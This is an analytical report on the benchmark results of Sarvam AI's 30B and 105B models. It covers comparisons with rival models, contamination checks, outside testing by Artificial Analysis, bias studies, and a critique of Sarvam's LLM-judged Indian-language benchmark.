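The larger model, Sarvam 105B, does better against its peers. These are its results on the main benchmarks, and the last row gives the count for the full table.

| Benchmark | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
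|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 87.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| Arena Hard v2 | 71.0 | 68.1 | 88.5 | 68.2 |
| BrowseComp | 49.5 | 21.3 | – | 38.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 34.5 or 60.9 |
| Tau2 | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |
| **Sarvam 105B ahead in** | | 13 of 14 | 5 of 13 | 11 or 12 of 14 |

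Sarvam's claim that the 105B "matches or outperforms most" models of its class holds against GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-Next, but GPT-OSS-120B is stronger overall. GPT-OSS-120B leads Sarvam 105B in eight rows of Sarvam's table, by 17.5 points on Arena Hard and by up to 6 on the others. Its lead would be wider with OpenAI's own scores, which are 92.5 on AIME and 62.4 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 90.0 and 50.6 in Sarvam's table. Sarvam also reports an AIME score of 96.7 for its own model with tools, but gives no score with tools for the rivals in this table. OpenAI reports 97.9 for GPT-OSS-120B with tools.

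Sarvam 105B does best on agent tasks that don't involve software. It has the highest score in the table on both BrowseComp and Tau2, although the table has no BrowseComp score for GPT-OSS-120B. This fits its training, which included long records of tool use.

Sarvam 105B's weak point is repairing software. It trails GLM-4.5-Air by almost 13 points on SWE-bench Verified and may have come last, because Qwen3-Next's score is 34.46 in the release text but 60.9 in Sarvam AI's model card. Sarvam does not explain the difference. The release text also shows two websites that the 105B wrote from single prompts, including a searchable catalogue of Pokémon. But the prompts described the pages in great detail, and building a new page to a detailed brief is a different skill from finding a fault in a large program that other people wrote. On Writing Bench, which is in the model card but not the release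 text, Sarvam 105B scores 80.5, the lowest of the four models.

Sarvam separately compares the 105B with older models it considers larger, on nine benchmarks. The 105B scores higher than DeepSeek R1 (the May 2025 version) on five, Gemini 2.5 Flash on five, OpenAI's o4-mini on three and Claude 4 Sonnet on seven. It beats all four on BrowseComp, Tau2 and the February HMMT, and trails all four on MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench Verified. Sarvam's measurements therefore support Kumar's statement at the launch that the 105B outperforms R1 on several benchmarks.

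One of the wins over R1 is probably a mistake. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from academic experts, Sarvam lists 11.2 for the 105B and 8.5 for R1. Alibaba's table lists 17.7 for the May 2025 version of R1, and Sarvam's 8.5 may belong to the original version from January. Sarvam left HLE out of its comparisons with models of similar size, where the 105B would have looked weaker. Without tools, GPT-OSS-120B scores 14.9 by OpenAI's measurement, and GLM 4.7 Flash, a model the size of Sarvam 30B, scores 14.4 by Z.ai's.

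### Two tests on fresh questions

Any public benchmark can become contaminated, meaning that its questions or answers end up in a model's training text. The model may then recall a solution instead of working it out, and its score will overstate how well it handles new problems. The developer may not know this has happened, because many websites discuss well-known problems. Mavrin notes that SWE-bench Verified has a contamination problem too.

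Sarvam says both models have a knowledge cutoff of June 2025. The 2025 AIME and the February 2025 HMMT came before that date, and the November 2025 HMMT came after it. Sarvam 30B scored 73.3 on the February HMMT and 74.2 on the November one, and Sarvam 105B scored 85.8 on both. If the models had relied on remembered solutions, their scores should have dropped in November, unless the later problems were easier. Their scores did not drop, which is mildly reassuring, but the cutoff may describe only the pre-training text, and Sarvam could have added newer mathematics problems in post-training.

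The company also ran two tests on questions from the weeks before the release, which are much less likely to have been in the training data. It gave Sarvam 105B a paper that students sat on 28 January 2026 for JEE Main, the national entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges.

| Subject | First attempt | Two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Chemistry | 23 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
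| Physics | 22 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

A score of 70 out of 75 on the first attempt is a strong result. The two-attempt column is less informative, because a question counts as solved if either answer is right, and a student gets only one attempt.

Twelve of the questions contained diagrams, which Sarvam 105B can't process, so Google's Gemini 3 Pro described them in words. Interpreting a circuit or force diagram is often a large part of solving a physics problem, so a description can give away some of the solution. Even with these descriptions, most of the physics errors were on diagram questions.

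New questions can also be very similar to old ones. In one problem that Sarvam reproduces, the student has to find the mean free path of a gas molecule, the average distance it travels between collisions. The question gives the molecule's diameter, the temperature and the pressure, which the student puts into a standard formula. A model that has seen hundreds of such exercises can solve this one without having seen it before. The result is good evidence that Sarvam 105B can handle school physics, chemistry and mathematics, but weaker evidence that it can solve unfamiliar kinds of problem.

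The other test used a February 2026 contest on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Sarvam had both models write Python programs for eight problems and submitted them by hand to the site, which checked whether they were correct. Sarvam 30B solved four problems at the first attempt and five when it had four attempts. Sarvam 105B solved six at the first attempt and no more with four, which suggests that the remaining two problems were beyond it.

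Contest problems usually require a new combination of known methods, so this is a better test of reasoning than the exam. But this was an easier contest, from Division 3, which Codeforces aims at less experienced programmers. It had eight problems, so each is worth 12.5 percentage points, and the two models' scores differ by two problems.

Sarvam's results on the two tests support the claim that its models can solve problems they haven't seen. They don't show whether the models are competitive with rivals such as Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B, because Sarvam did not publish any rival's results on either test.

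### Saturated benchmarks and missing scores

On Math500, the four models in Sarvam's 105B table score between 97.0 and 98.6, a range of eight questions out of 500. Sarvam 105B comes first, but a lead this small is almost no evidence that it is the best of the four at mathematics. Math500 is saturated, meaning that most good models score so near the top that it can no longer separate them. Beyond AIME separates the same four models more clearly, with scores from 51.0 to 69.1.

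Agarwal and Jain collected published scores in August 2026 and compared Indian models with the leading foreign ones. They also looked for models of comparable size, which they defined as roughly 12 to 50 billion active parameters.

| Benchmark | Sarvam 105B | Best comparable model | Best leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90.6 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Math500 | 98.6 | Not reported | Not reported |
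| MMLU-Pro | 81.7 | Not reported | 91.6 (Claude Opus 5) |
| LiveCodeBench | 71.7 | Not reported | 82.6 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.7 | 87.2 (Inkling) | 94.1 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| BrowseComp | 49.5 | 77.1 (Inkling) | 91.2 (Kimi K3) |

Sarvam's highest scores are on benchmarks that the leading developers no longer report, as are the 30B's 92.1 on HumanEval and 92.7 on MBPP. Sarvam 105B trails the leading developers' models by wide margins on the benchmarks they do report. On GPQA Diamond, it gets 21.3% of the questions wrong, 3.6 times GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.9%.

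Sarvam claimed to compete with models of similar size that were available around its release, and never claimed to match the best models of August, so this comparison does not test the same thing as the company's own tables. The "comparable" models are also not very close in size. Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, has 975 billion parameters, nine times as many as Sarvam 105B, and uses four times as many for each token. The survey is most useful to someone choosing a model for difficult work, who cares more about the quality of the answers than about whether the models are in the same class.

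One row of the survey, which the table above leaves out, is unfair to Sarvam. Under the heading "with tools", Agarwal and Jain compare Sarvam 105B's 11.2 on HLE with 64.7 for Claude Opus 5. Sarvam does not say in its release text that the model used tools on this benchmark, and tools can raise the score considerably. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, scores 10.9 without tools and 17.3 with them. Sarvam 105B would very probably still be far behind, but the published scores don't show by how much.

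Agarwal and Jain also warn against treating a missing score as a missing ability. A developer may not have run the test, may have kept the result private, or may have a model to which the test doesn't apply. Anthropic does not publish results on several coding benchmarks, so Claude Opus 5 is absent from those comparisons, though it leads another one. Ten of the 12 organisations that the IndiaAI Mission supports had published no scores on any of the benchmarks in the survey, while Sarvam had published by far the most. If the government judged developers only by their published scores, they would have a reason to hide poor results.

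Agarwal and Jain found no Indian results on the agentic coding benchmarks they surveyed, such as SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, and concluded that nobody could tell whether the models were weak at these tasks or their scores had just not been reported. But both Sarvam models trail several of their peers on SWE-bench Verified, which tests a similar skill and was not in the survey. Both also scored below 3% on an outside test of terminal use by Artificial Analysis (2026). These results make a real weakness more likely than the missing scores alone would suggest.

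## What outside testers found on general tasks

In April 2026, four weeks after Sarvam released the weights, Artificial Analysis published its test of the two models. On its Intelligence Index, which runs from 0 to 100, Sarvam 105B scored 18 and Sarvam 30B scored 12. Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B scored about twice as high as Sarvam 30B, although Sarvam 30B comes close to them in Sarvam's own tables.

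### How the Intelligence Index works

The index is a weighted average of scores on tests that the firm runs itself. Version 4.0, used from January to June 2026, had ten tests in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Test | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA | Complete office tasks and hand in the resulting files |
| | Tau2, telecoms part | Help simulated customers with phone problems |
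| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard | Do difficult jobs by typing commands into a computer's terminal |
| | SciCode | Write programs for scientific problems |
| General | AA-LCR | Answer questions about long documents |
| | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts, and decline to answer when unsure |
| | IFBench | Follow precise instructions |
| Scientific reasoning | GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions |
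| | Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Answer very hard questions from academic experts |
| | CritPt | Solve physics research problems |

According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis gives every model the same instructions, in English and without worked examples. Only the first attempt counts, though the firm repeats some tests and averages the results. It lets reasoning models write as many tokens as their developer allows and follows the developer's advice on temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 30B (High) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* identifies the listed version of the smaller model as the reasoning version, and the scores of 18 and 12 are for reasoning mode.

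Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. The same model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored about 24 on version 4.0 but 15 on version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0420 vs gpt-oss-20b*. The firm had replaced some of the tests with harder ones and changed how much each test counted.

### The launch claim against the rivals it named

These scores are from version 4.0, and all are for reasoning mode except Gemma's. The figures for Gemma, GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron 3 Nano come from two other articles published that month, Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026) and *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026).

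| Around 100 billion parameters | Score | Around 20 to 30 billion parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33 | GLM 4.7 Flash | 30 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 27 | GPT-OSS-20B | about 24 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 23 | Nemotron 3 Nano | about 24 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 22 | Qwen3-30B | 22 |
| **Sarvam 105B** | **18** | **Sarvam 30B** | **12** |
| | | Gemma 3 27B | 10 |
| | | Sarvam-M | 8 |

Sarvam 30B beats only one of the rivals Sarvam named at the launch, Gemma 3, and only by two points. Gemma 3 dates from March 2025 and does not reason before it answers. Sarvam 30B isn't competitive with Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B or Nemotron on this index.

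The launch comparison, however, covered mathematics and writing correct code, and version 4.0 of the index doesn't test competition mathematics or contest programming. A low score therefore doesn't refute Sarvam's claim about those skills, though it does count against the broader description of the models as "globally competitive for their class".

Sarvam 30B activates slightly fewer parameters per token than its peers, 2.4 billion compared with about 3 billion for Qwen3-30B, but this can't explain much of the gap. Google's Gemma 4 E2B, released about a month after Sarvam's models, scored 15 with 2.3 billion active parameters and only 5.1 billion in total. Gemma 4 E4B, with 8 billion parameters, scored 19, one point more than Sarvam 105B.

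Artificial Analysis also writes that all four of Sarvam 105B's rivals in the table activate more parameters than it does. That is wrong for GPT-OSS-120B, which activates 5.1 billion according to OpenAI, half as many as Sarvam 105B. GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest model in the larger class, therefore also needs less computation per token than Sarvam 105B.

The new models compare more favourably with Sarvam-M. Sarvam 30B scores one and a half times as high as Sarvam-M while using about a tenth of the parameters per token, and Sarvam 105B scores more than twice as high. Sarvam-M benefited from Mistral's pre-training, whereas Sarvam achieved these gains without a foreign base model.

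### Office tasks and terminal work

Sarvam 105B does relatively better on agentic tasks than it does overall. Artificial Analysis gives it 25 on a separate agentic index, ahead of GLM-4.5-Air at 21 and INTELLECT-3 at 20, which both have higher overall scores.

Part of this lead comes from GDPval-AA. An LLM judge compares the files that two models produced for the same task, and the firm turns the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Sarvam 105B has a rating of 773 and GLM-4.5-Air has 665. On the usual Elo scale, the expected share of wins for the higher-rated model is

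1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

With a 108-point lead, Sarvam 105B should win about 65% of its comparisons with GLM-4.5-Air. Sarvam's own tables also show it ahead of GLM-4.5-Air on customer service and web search.

Terminal-Bench Hard is its worst result among the coding tests with published scores. The test has 44 tasks, such as recovering a password or modernising an old COBOL program. Each model tries every task three times, so a percentage score can be converted into a number of successful attempts out of 132.

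| Model | Score | Successes in 132 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 20.5% | 27 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 9.1% | 12 |
| Sarvam 30B | 2.3% | 3 |
| Sarvam 105B | 1.5% | 2 |

The two Sarvam models differ by one success, which is too small a difference to be meaningful, but the gap between them and GLM-4.5-Air is far too large to be luck. The tasks require a model to plan a long series of commands, read the error messages and correct itself. Every check has to pass, so a single mistake can make the model fail the task. Software repair was also Sarvam 105B's weak point in the company's own results, so a developer looking for a coding agent has two independent reasons to choose another model.

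### A knowledge test that penalises wrong answers

AA-Omniscience asks 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain that the model has no search tool and receives an instruction to answer only if it is confident. Another model then grades each answer. The score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

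Partly correct answers and refusals count as zero. The score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as correct ones gets 0.

Sarvam 105B scored −60 and Sarvam 30B scored −72. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so −60 could mean 20% correct and 80% incorrect, or 10% correct, 70% incorrect and 20% unanswered. Sarvam 105B therefore answered at most 20% of the questions correctly and at least 60% incorrectly. Sarvam 30B answered at most 14% correctly and at least 72% incorrectly.

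Abstaining would raise these scores without any new knowledge. The table starts with a model that answers everything and gets 20% right.

| What the model does | Correct | Incorrect | Unanswered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers every question | 20% | 80% | 0% | −60 |
| Declines half of those it would get wrong | 20% | 40% | 40% | −20 |
| Also declines a quarter of those it would get right | 15% | 40% | 45% | −25 |
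| Declines every question | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The third row is more realistic than the second, because a model can't perfectly separate its good guesses from its bad ones. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it changes the model's expected score in proportion to p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

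Jackson and colleagues report that Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, answered 16% of the questions correctly, which is within the range possible for Sarvam 105B. But of the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer to only 26%. That is about 22% of all questions, so its score was about −6.

Artificial Analysis says that small models tend to score low on this test because they have less room to store facts. Qwen3.5 27B scored −42, while a model in the same family with 397 billion parameters scored −30. Size doesn't fully explain Sarvam's results, though. Artificial Analysis gave Gemma 4 E2B a score of −24, and that model has a twentieth as many parameters as Sarvam 105B. It attributes the Sarvam models' low scores to the fact that they attempt far more questions than comparable models do, instead of abstaining.

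Training may have encouraged the habit. If a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, guessing can raise its reward but never lower it. Sarvam trained its models on tasks with automatic checks of this kind, and its published account doesn't mention rewards for admitting ignorance. Jackson and colleagues make the same criticism of the wider field, because most benchmarks also give no credit for abstaining.

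The result means users shouldn't rely on either model's memory for obscure facts. A search tool helps only if the model uses it, and an overconfident model may answer from memory instead.

### Why Sarvam's own scores look better

Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. Version 4.0 of the index includes only GPQA Diamond and part of Tau2 from the 15 benchmarks in Sarvam's table for the 30B. The 30B trails both Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B on these two in Sarvam's own figures. Artificial Analysis also removed MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 in version 4.0, and Sarvam 30B does much better on those relative to Qwen.

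The index was revised because the previous version had become saturated. VentureBeat reports that top models scored 73 on that version and 50 or below on version 4.0. A developer can truthfully report that its model nearly matches its rivals on older tests, even if the models differ widely on harder ones.

Hard tests can also hide differences between models when most small ones fail nearly every task. This may be why Sarvam 30B leads Gemma by only two points on the index despite a 42-point lead on LiveCodeBench. The index probably understates Sarvam 30B's advantage in the contest programming that LiveCodeBench measures.

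Sarvam reports that the 105B leads GLM-4.5-Air on GPQA Diamond and Tau2, which are both in the index, so the model's five-point overall deficit must come mainly from other tests. Terminal-Bench Hard could account for about half of it. If that test makes up half of the coding category, or an eighth of the index, a 19-point gap lowers the total by 2.4 points. HLE probably contributes as well, since Sarvam's own score of 11.2 for the 105B is no better than the 11.65 that *OpenCompass* (2026), a report on a general testing platform, gives for Qwen3-30B.

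#### The harness

The test harness may have lowered Sarvam's scores on terminal tasks. Artificial Analysis ran every model in the same harness, Terminus 2, with at most 100 rounds of planning and commands per task. That treats the models equally, but a model may fail because it learned to call tools differently, as Mavrin found with GPT-OSS-20B on SWE-bench Verified. Sarvam reports that the 105B repairs 45% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, which is hard to reconcile with two successes in 132 attempts at terminal tasks unless those tasks are much harder for it or the harness doesn't suit it.

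Even so, the harness on this one test can't explain the ranking. Terminal-Bench Hard makes up less than a quarter of the index. Matching GLM-4.5-Air's 20.5% on it would have added less than 4.8 points to Sarvam 105B's index score, leaving it below 23, and less than 4.6 points to Sarvam 30B's, leaving it below 17 and still well behind Qwen3-30B.

Reruns of a rival model also suggest that the choice of harness affects scores less on ordinary question-and-answer tests. *OpenCompass* reports results for the Qwen model in Sarvam's table, and it used the same software to test every model.

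| Benchmark | Qwen3-30B in Sarvam's table | Qwen3-30B in OpenCompass |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 85.0 | 86.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.9 | 79.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 66.0 | 59.4 |

Three of the four scores change by less than four points. The drop on LiveCodeBench is larger, possibly because of a different selection of problems. Sarvam's figures for this rival are therefore roughly right, and if anything slightly too high. A similar rerun of Sarvam 30B would be the most direct check of the company's scores, since the index no longer includes most of the tests those scores come from.

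#### Reasoning settings and token limits

A low reasoning setting is an unlikely explanation, because Artificial Analysis tested both models in reasoning mode and its page for the 30B is labelled "High". Limits on reply length could have mattered more, because Sarvam's hosted service, on its ordinary plans, cuts replies off far earlier than the company did in its own mathematics tests. In April, Artificial Analysis listed Sarvam's service as the only one offering the models, so it may have tested them there. If it did, and the ordinary limits applied to its account, the service would have cut off some of the models' longest answers.

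The context window may also have lowered Sarvam 30B's score on the long-document test, because documents longer than the 65,000 tokens the firm lists for the model would not fit. This could affect only one of the ten tests, and it doesn't apply to Sarvam 105B, which has a larger window.

#### Training towards familiar tests

A developer can raise its models' scores on well-known benchmarks by training on similar tasks, even without using the test questions. Sarvam AI took some of its fine-tuning prompts from open datasets, and its reinforcement learning concentrated on mathematics, programming, science and tool use. The results fit this kind of training, since Sarvam 30B is close to Qwen on mathematics and contest programming but far behind it on a broader and newer set of tests.

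Memorised answers are a less likely explanation, because the models also did well when Sarvam tested them on new questions. They seem to have learned factual recall and terminal work less well than the skills that popular benchmarks measure.

Sarvam's rivals also train for popular benchmarks, so that explains the gap only if Sarvam's training was narrower than theirs. This is plausible, because Sarvam is training its first models of this size and has had less time to build training tasks for skills those benchmarks don't cover. The choice of tests is the better-supported explanation, because it follows from the two lists of benchmarks and from Sarvam's own scores on the benchmarks that appear in both.

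### Bias and resistance to misuse

*RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested Sarvam 105B for bias in financial advice. It used 39,150 prompts in English and Hinglish in which an Indian technology worker or graduate asks for a number, such as the salary to expect, the counter-offer to make or the price to charge a customer. The prompts kept the person's qualifications the same and changed one detail at a time: caste, religion, region, gender, disability, or whether the person comes from a city or a village.

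The researchers compared the answers in pairs, measuring the gap as the difference between two amounts divided by their average. If a model suggests a salary of Rs 9 lakh (Rs 900,000) to one graduate and Rs 11 lakh to another with the same degree and grades, the gap is 2 / 10, or 20%. The average gap was 20.2% across nine models, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers found systematic differences for all six kinds of detail, and the models rarely refused to answer.

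This average doesn't show whether Sarvam 105B is more or less biased than the other eight models. It also includes some variation unrelated to prejudice, because any change in a prompt can alter the number a model produces. Nair and colleagues therefore also checked whether the same groups repeatedly received higher or lower amounts. They turned reasoning off where they could, so the results may differ with it on. Still, it makes sense to leave out caste and religion when asking one of these models what to charge, since neither should affect the answer.

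The evidence on harmful requests comes from earlier Sarvam models. In *Inspect India Evals* (2026), India's electronics ministry tested Sarvam-M and four other open-weight models with prompts about fraud, violence and other crimes in English and four Indian languages. All five models refused every prompt, so this test can't show which is safest. The ministry also combined several safety and fairness tests into an index, on which Sarvam-M and Google's Gemma 2 27B tied for first with 80%. The ministry isn't a fully independent tester, because it runs the programme that subsidised Sarvam's training.

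Attackers usually disguise their requests, and *IndicJR* (2026) tested 12 models against disguised requests in South Asian languages. An earlier Sarvam model and two Meta models were among the most vulnerable, and nearly all of the attacks on the Sarvam model succeeded. The two studies are compatible, because a model can refuse a plain request and still comply with a disguised version of it.

Neither result applies directly to the 2026 models, which have different weights and went through new safety training. No outside test of how Sarvam 30B or Sarvam 105B responds to harmful requests appears to have been published. Until there is one, companies that offer either model to the public should test its refusals in the languages their customers use.

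## Sarvam's Indian-language benchmark

Most of Sarvam's evidence that its models lead in Indian languages comes from a test it wrote and published with the weights in March 2026. In this test, later known as IndiVibe, two models answer the same prompt and a third model judges which answer is better. Sarvam 105B won 90% of these comparisons on average, and Sarvam 30B won 89%. The company also published a score for the 30B on MILU, an exam-based test that counts correct answers, but Qwen3-30B scores higher on that test.

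### From an English prompt to a verdict

Sarvam AI started with 110 English prompts: 50 for general chat and 20 each for STEM subjects, mathematics and coding. It translated them into all 22 scheduled languages and wrote each translation in both the native script and Latin letters. That makes 110 × 22 × 2 = 4,840 prompts.

The judge, Google's Gemini 3, compares the two answers on four dimensions: fluency, correct language and script, usefulness (relevance, completeness and correctness), and verbosity. Sarvam considered it unreliable to check complex reasoning directly in languages with little online text, so it had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 write reference answers in English, which the judge uses only to assess usefulness.

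Suppose a prompt asks what a shirt cost before a 20% discount if it now costs Rs 800. In romanized Hindi, this might become "20% discount ke baad shirt Rs 800 ki hai, pehle kitne ki thi?" Claude Opus 4 answers the English version and gets 800 / 0.8 = Rs 1,000. Sarvam 30B and a rival model then answer the Hindi version. Both get Rs 1,000, but the rival explains its answer in Devanagari, Hindi's native script. Gemini 3 should rate the two answers about equally useful, because both match Claude's, but prefer Sarvam's on language and script. It also compares their fluency and verbosity. The models then answer the same problem in 43 other versions, such as Tamil in its own script and romanized Bengali.

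Strong models do sometimes answer in the wrong script or language. In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) asked four models to rewrite 142 English exchanges in romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. Gemini 2.5 Flash used native script in 17% of its Telugu answers, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B left 16% of its Kannada answers in English. GPT-5.5 almost never did either. A model that reliably uses the right script could therefore win a fair number of comparisons against some rivals for that reason alone.

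### What a 90% win rate means

| | Sarvam 105B | Sarvam 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate over all dimensions | 90% | 89% |
| Average on STEM, mathematics and coding | 84% | 87% |

In its text, Sarvam gives these averages without naming the opponents or breaking the results down by language, and says only that the 105B "significantly outperforms all models we evaluated". An average win rate of 90% could mean 90% against every rival, or 99% against a weak one and 81% against a strong one.

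The 30B's higher figure on technical prompts doesn't mean it is better at mathematics than the 105B. In its other tables, Sarvam compared each model with rivals of roughly its own size. If it did the same here, the 105B's rivals were stronger.

A win rate also doesn't directly measure how many answers are correct. Suppose two models each attempt 100 mathematics problems. Both solve the same 50, both fail the same 40, and each solves five that the other gets wrong, so both score 55%. If the judge picks the correct answer whenever only one is correct, and otherwise picks the model with the better Hindi, the model with the better Hindi wins 95 of the 100 comparisons.

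Only one of the four dimensions, usefulness, includes correctness. If all four count equally, Sarvam 105B's 90% average means it won at least 60% of the usefulness comparisons (4 × 90 − 300), even if it won every comparison on the other three dimensions. The minimum for Sarvam 30B is 56%. For the technical prompts, the minimums are only 36% and 48%, respectively. The real figures are probably higher, because a perfect record on the other three dimensions is unlikely, but the averages alone don't show that either model gave more useful technical answers than its rivals.

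The win rate also doesn't show how much better the answers were. A model whose answers are always slightly better will have a win rate of 100% if the judge always picks them, even though a user might hardly notice the difference. In *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues had native speakers rate answers from 14 models in Indian languages and Indian English on a scale from 1 to 3. The best and worst models were only 0.25 points apart.

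### The choice of prompts

Sarvam's test includes romanized text, which makes it more realistic than most. Sharma and colleagues cite a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Latin letters, and they note that standard multilingual benchmarks contain only native script. Sarvam's test also covers all 22 scheduled languages, while *Samiksha* covers ten of them plus Indian English.

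The benchmark has only 110 source prompts, though, so its results are less precise than they would be with 4,840 unrelated prompts. The 44 versions of a prompt share the same content, so a model that handles it well in Hindi will often do so in Marathi too. Counting each version as a separate test gives a 95% margin of error of less than one point on a 90% win rate. Counting only the source prompts gives almost 6 points. The true margin is somewhere between, and Sarvam's lead is far larger than either. But a result for one subject in one language and script, such as coding in romanized Odia, is based on only 20 prompts. At an 85% win rate, the margin of error against each opponent is about 16 points.

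An average over 22 languages also gives Sanskrit, which few people speak at home, as much weight as Hindi. Sarvam 105B could average almost 90% by winning 80% of comparisons in the ten most widely spoken languages and 98% in the other 12. The 80% would be the relevant figure for most Indian users. But Sarvam concentrated its multilingual training text on the ten largest languages, so the model's lead may be just as big in those.

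Translation causes other problems. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat describe errors that leading models made when translating English benchmarks. The models dropped words like "except", which reversed the right answer, and could translate distinct programming terms such as "substring" and "subsequence" as the same everyday word. Even with special instructions for each benchmark and an automatic check, native speakers accepted only 73% of a sample of the translations that had passed the check. The share was 96% in Nepali but 47% in Tamil.

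Sarvam does not say who translated its prompts or whether native speakers checked them. A translation error would affect both models being compared, but not necessarily equally. The reference answers came from Claude Opus 4, which answered the English originals. If a translation changed the question, a model that answered the translated question correctly would not match the reference. A model that answered the original question instead, perhaps because the English problem was in its training data, would do better.

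Even a perfectly translated prompt reflects the concerns of the person who wrote it in English. For *Samiksha*, native speakers wrote 23,785 questions about health, law, education and finance, roughly 540 for each subject in each language. In one Kannada question, a person with diabetes is tired of taking tablets and asks how to manage without them. A good answer has to tactfully discourage stopping the tablets and suggest food and habits that suit the person's life. Even if Sarvam included Indian topics in its English prompts, a translation would be unlikely to capture how people phrase such questions themselves.

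### How reliable the judge is

Gemini 3 has to detect awkward grammar in Santali and Bodo as well as in Hindi, although it was probably trained on far less text in the smaller languages. In its account of the test, Sarvam does not mention having native speakers check Gemini's verdicts.

Researchers often measure how well a judge agrees with people using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

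A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. *Script Gap* (2025) tested a judge that decided whether a medical system had understood a patient's romanized message. In Hindi, the judge agreed with a person in 95% of 20 cases, but kappa was only 0.64. Nearly all the verdicts were the same, so the two would have agreed in about 86% of cases by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.49 in Nepali to 0.79 in Marathi.

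Other studies also found that language models agree fairly well with people on simple verdicts. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.63 between GPT-4o and human annotators on whether answers in South Asian languages were safe. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a Gemma model labelled whether other models had refused a request, and native speakers agreed with it almost perfectly in four of five Indian languages. In the fifth, Telugu, the native speaker rejected 68 of 320 labels.

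Judging the quality of a text is harder than spotting a refusal. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and native speakers score 72 romanized answers, and the scores differed by about 4 points out of 12 on average. One answer got 10.4 points from the model and 3 from the human reader. The researchers deliberately picked many faulty answers and had only one reader per language, so the disagreement on ordinary answers may be smaller. Half of Sarvam's prompts are romanized, so the finding is still a reason for caution about the scores on those prompts.

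Gemini was still a reasonable choice of judge. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested how well models predict people's preferences in seven languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model than the one Sarvam used, came first in Hindi with 65.5 out of 100 and a close second in Urdu with 54.2. The models as a group also did better in Hindi and Urdu than in English. But Hindi and Urdu have far more speakers and text than most scheduled languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, cites earlier work in which model judges agreed less with people in Bengali and Odia, and in which GPT-4 tended to score too generously in languages with less training data.

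Random mistakes by the judge, Gemini 3, can't explain Sarvam's results, because they would pull win rates toward 50% and make a real lead look smaller. Judging errors could inflate a win rate to 90% only if Gemini 3 systematically favored something in Sarvam's answers other than their quality.

According to the survey, LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and text they wrote themselves. Sarvam doesn't say whether it ran each comparison in both orders, the usual remedy for position bias. If Gemini 3 favours its own style, Sarvam would be at a disadvantage against any Google models in the comparison.

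Answer length may matter more. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares LLM judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. When the judges compared answers in pairs, with no control for length, they reversed the native speakers' ranking of the models. Scoring each answer separately avoided this reversal, but the judges' scores for language quality still had no statistically significant correlation with the native speakers'. Sarvam's judge assesses verbosity separately, but it could still score longer answers too highly on usefulness.

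These problems are likely to be worst in the smallest languages. Rival models are probably weakest there too, so the judge may be least reliable in the comparisons that favour Sarvam most. Native speakers could test this by checking a few hundred verdicts, with some from every language. Bhat and colleagues used human ratings to correct their LLM judges, which made the judges more reliable but did not remove their limitations.

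### Sarvam's part in the test

Sarvam chose the prompts, the judge and the opponents, and it stood to gain from a good result. It could also have used the test during development and kept the versions of its models that did best. Even if Sarvam had no intention of cheating, this would tend to give its models higher scores than they would get on a test the company had never seen.

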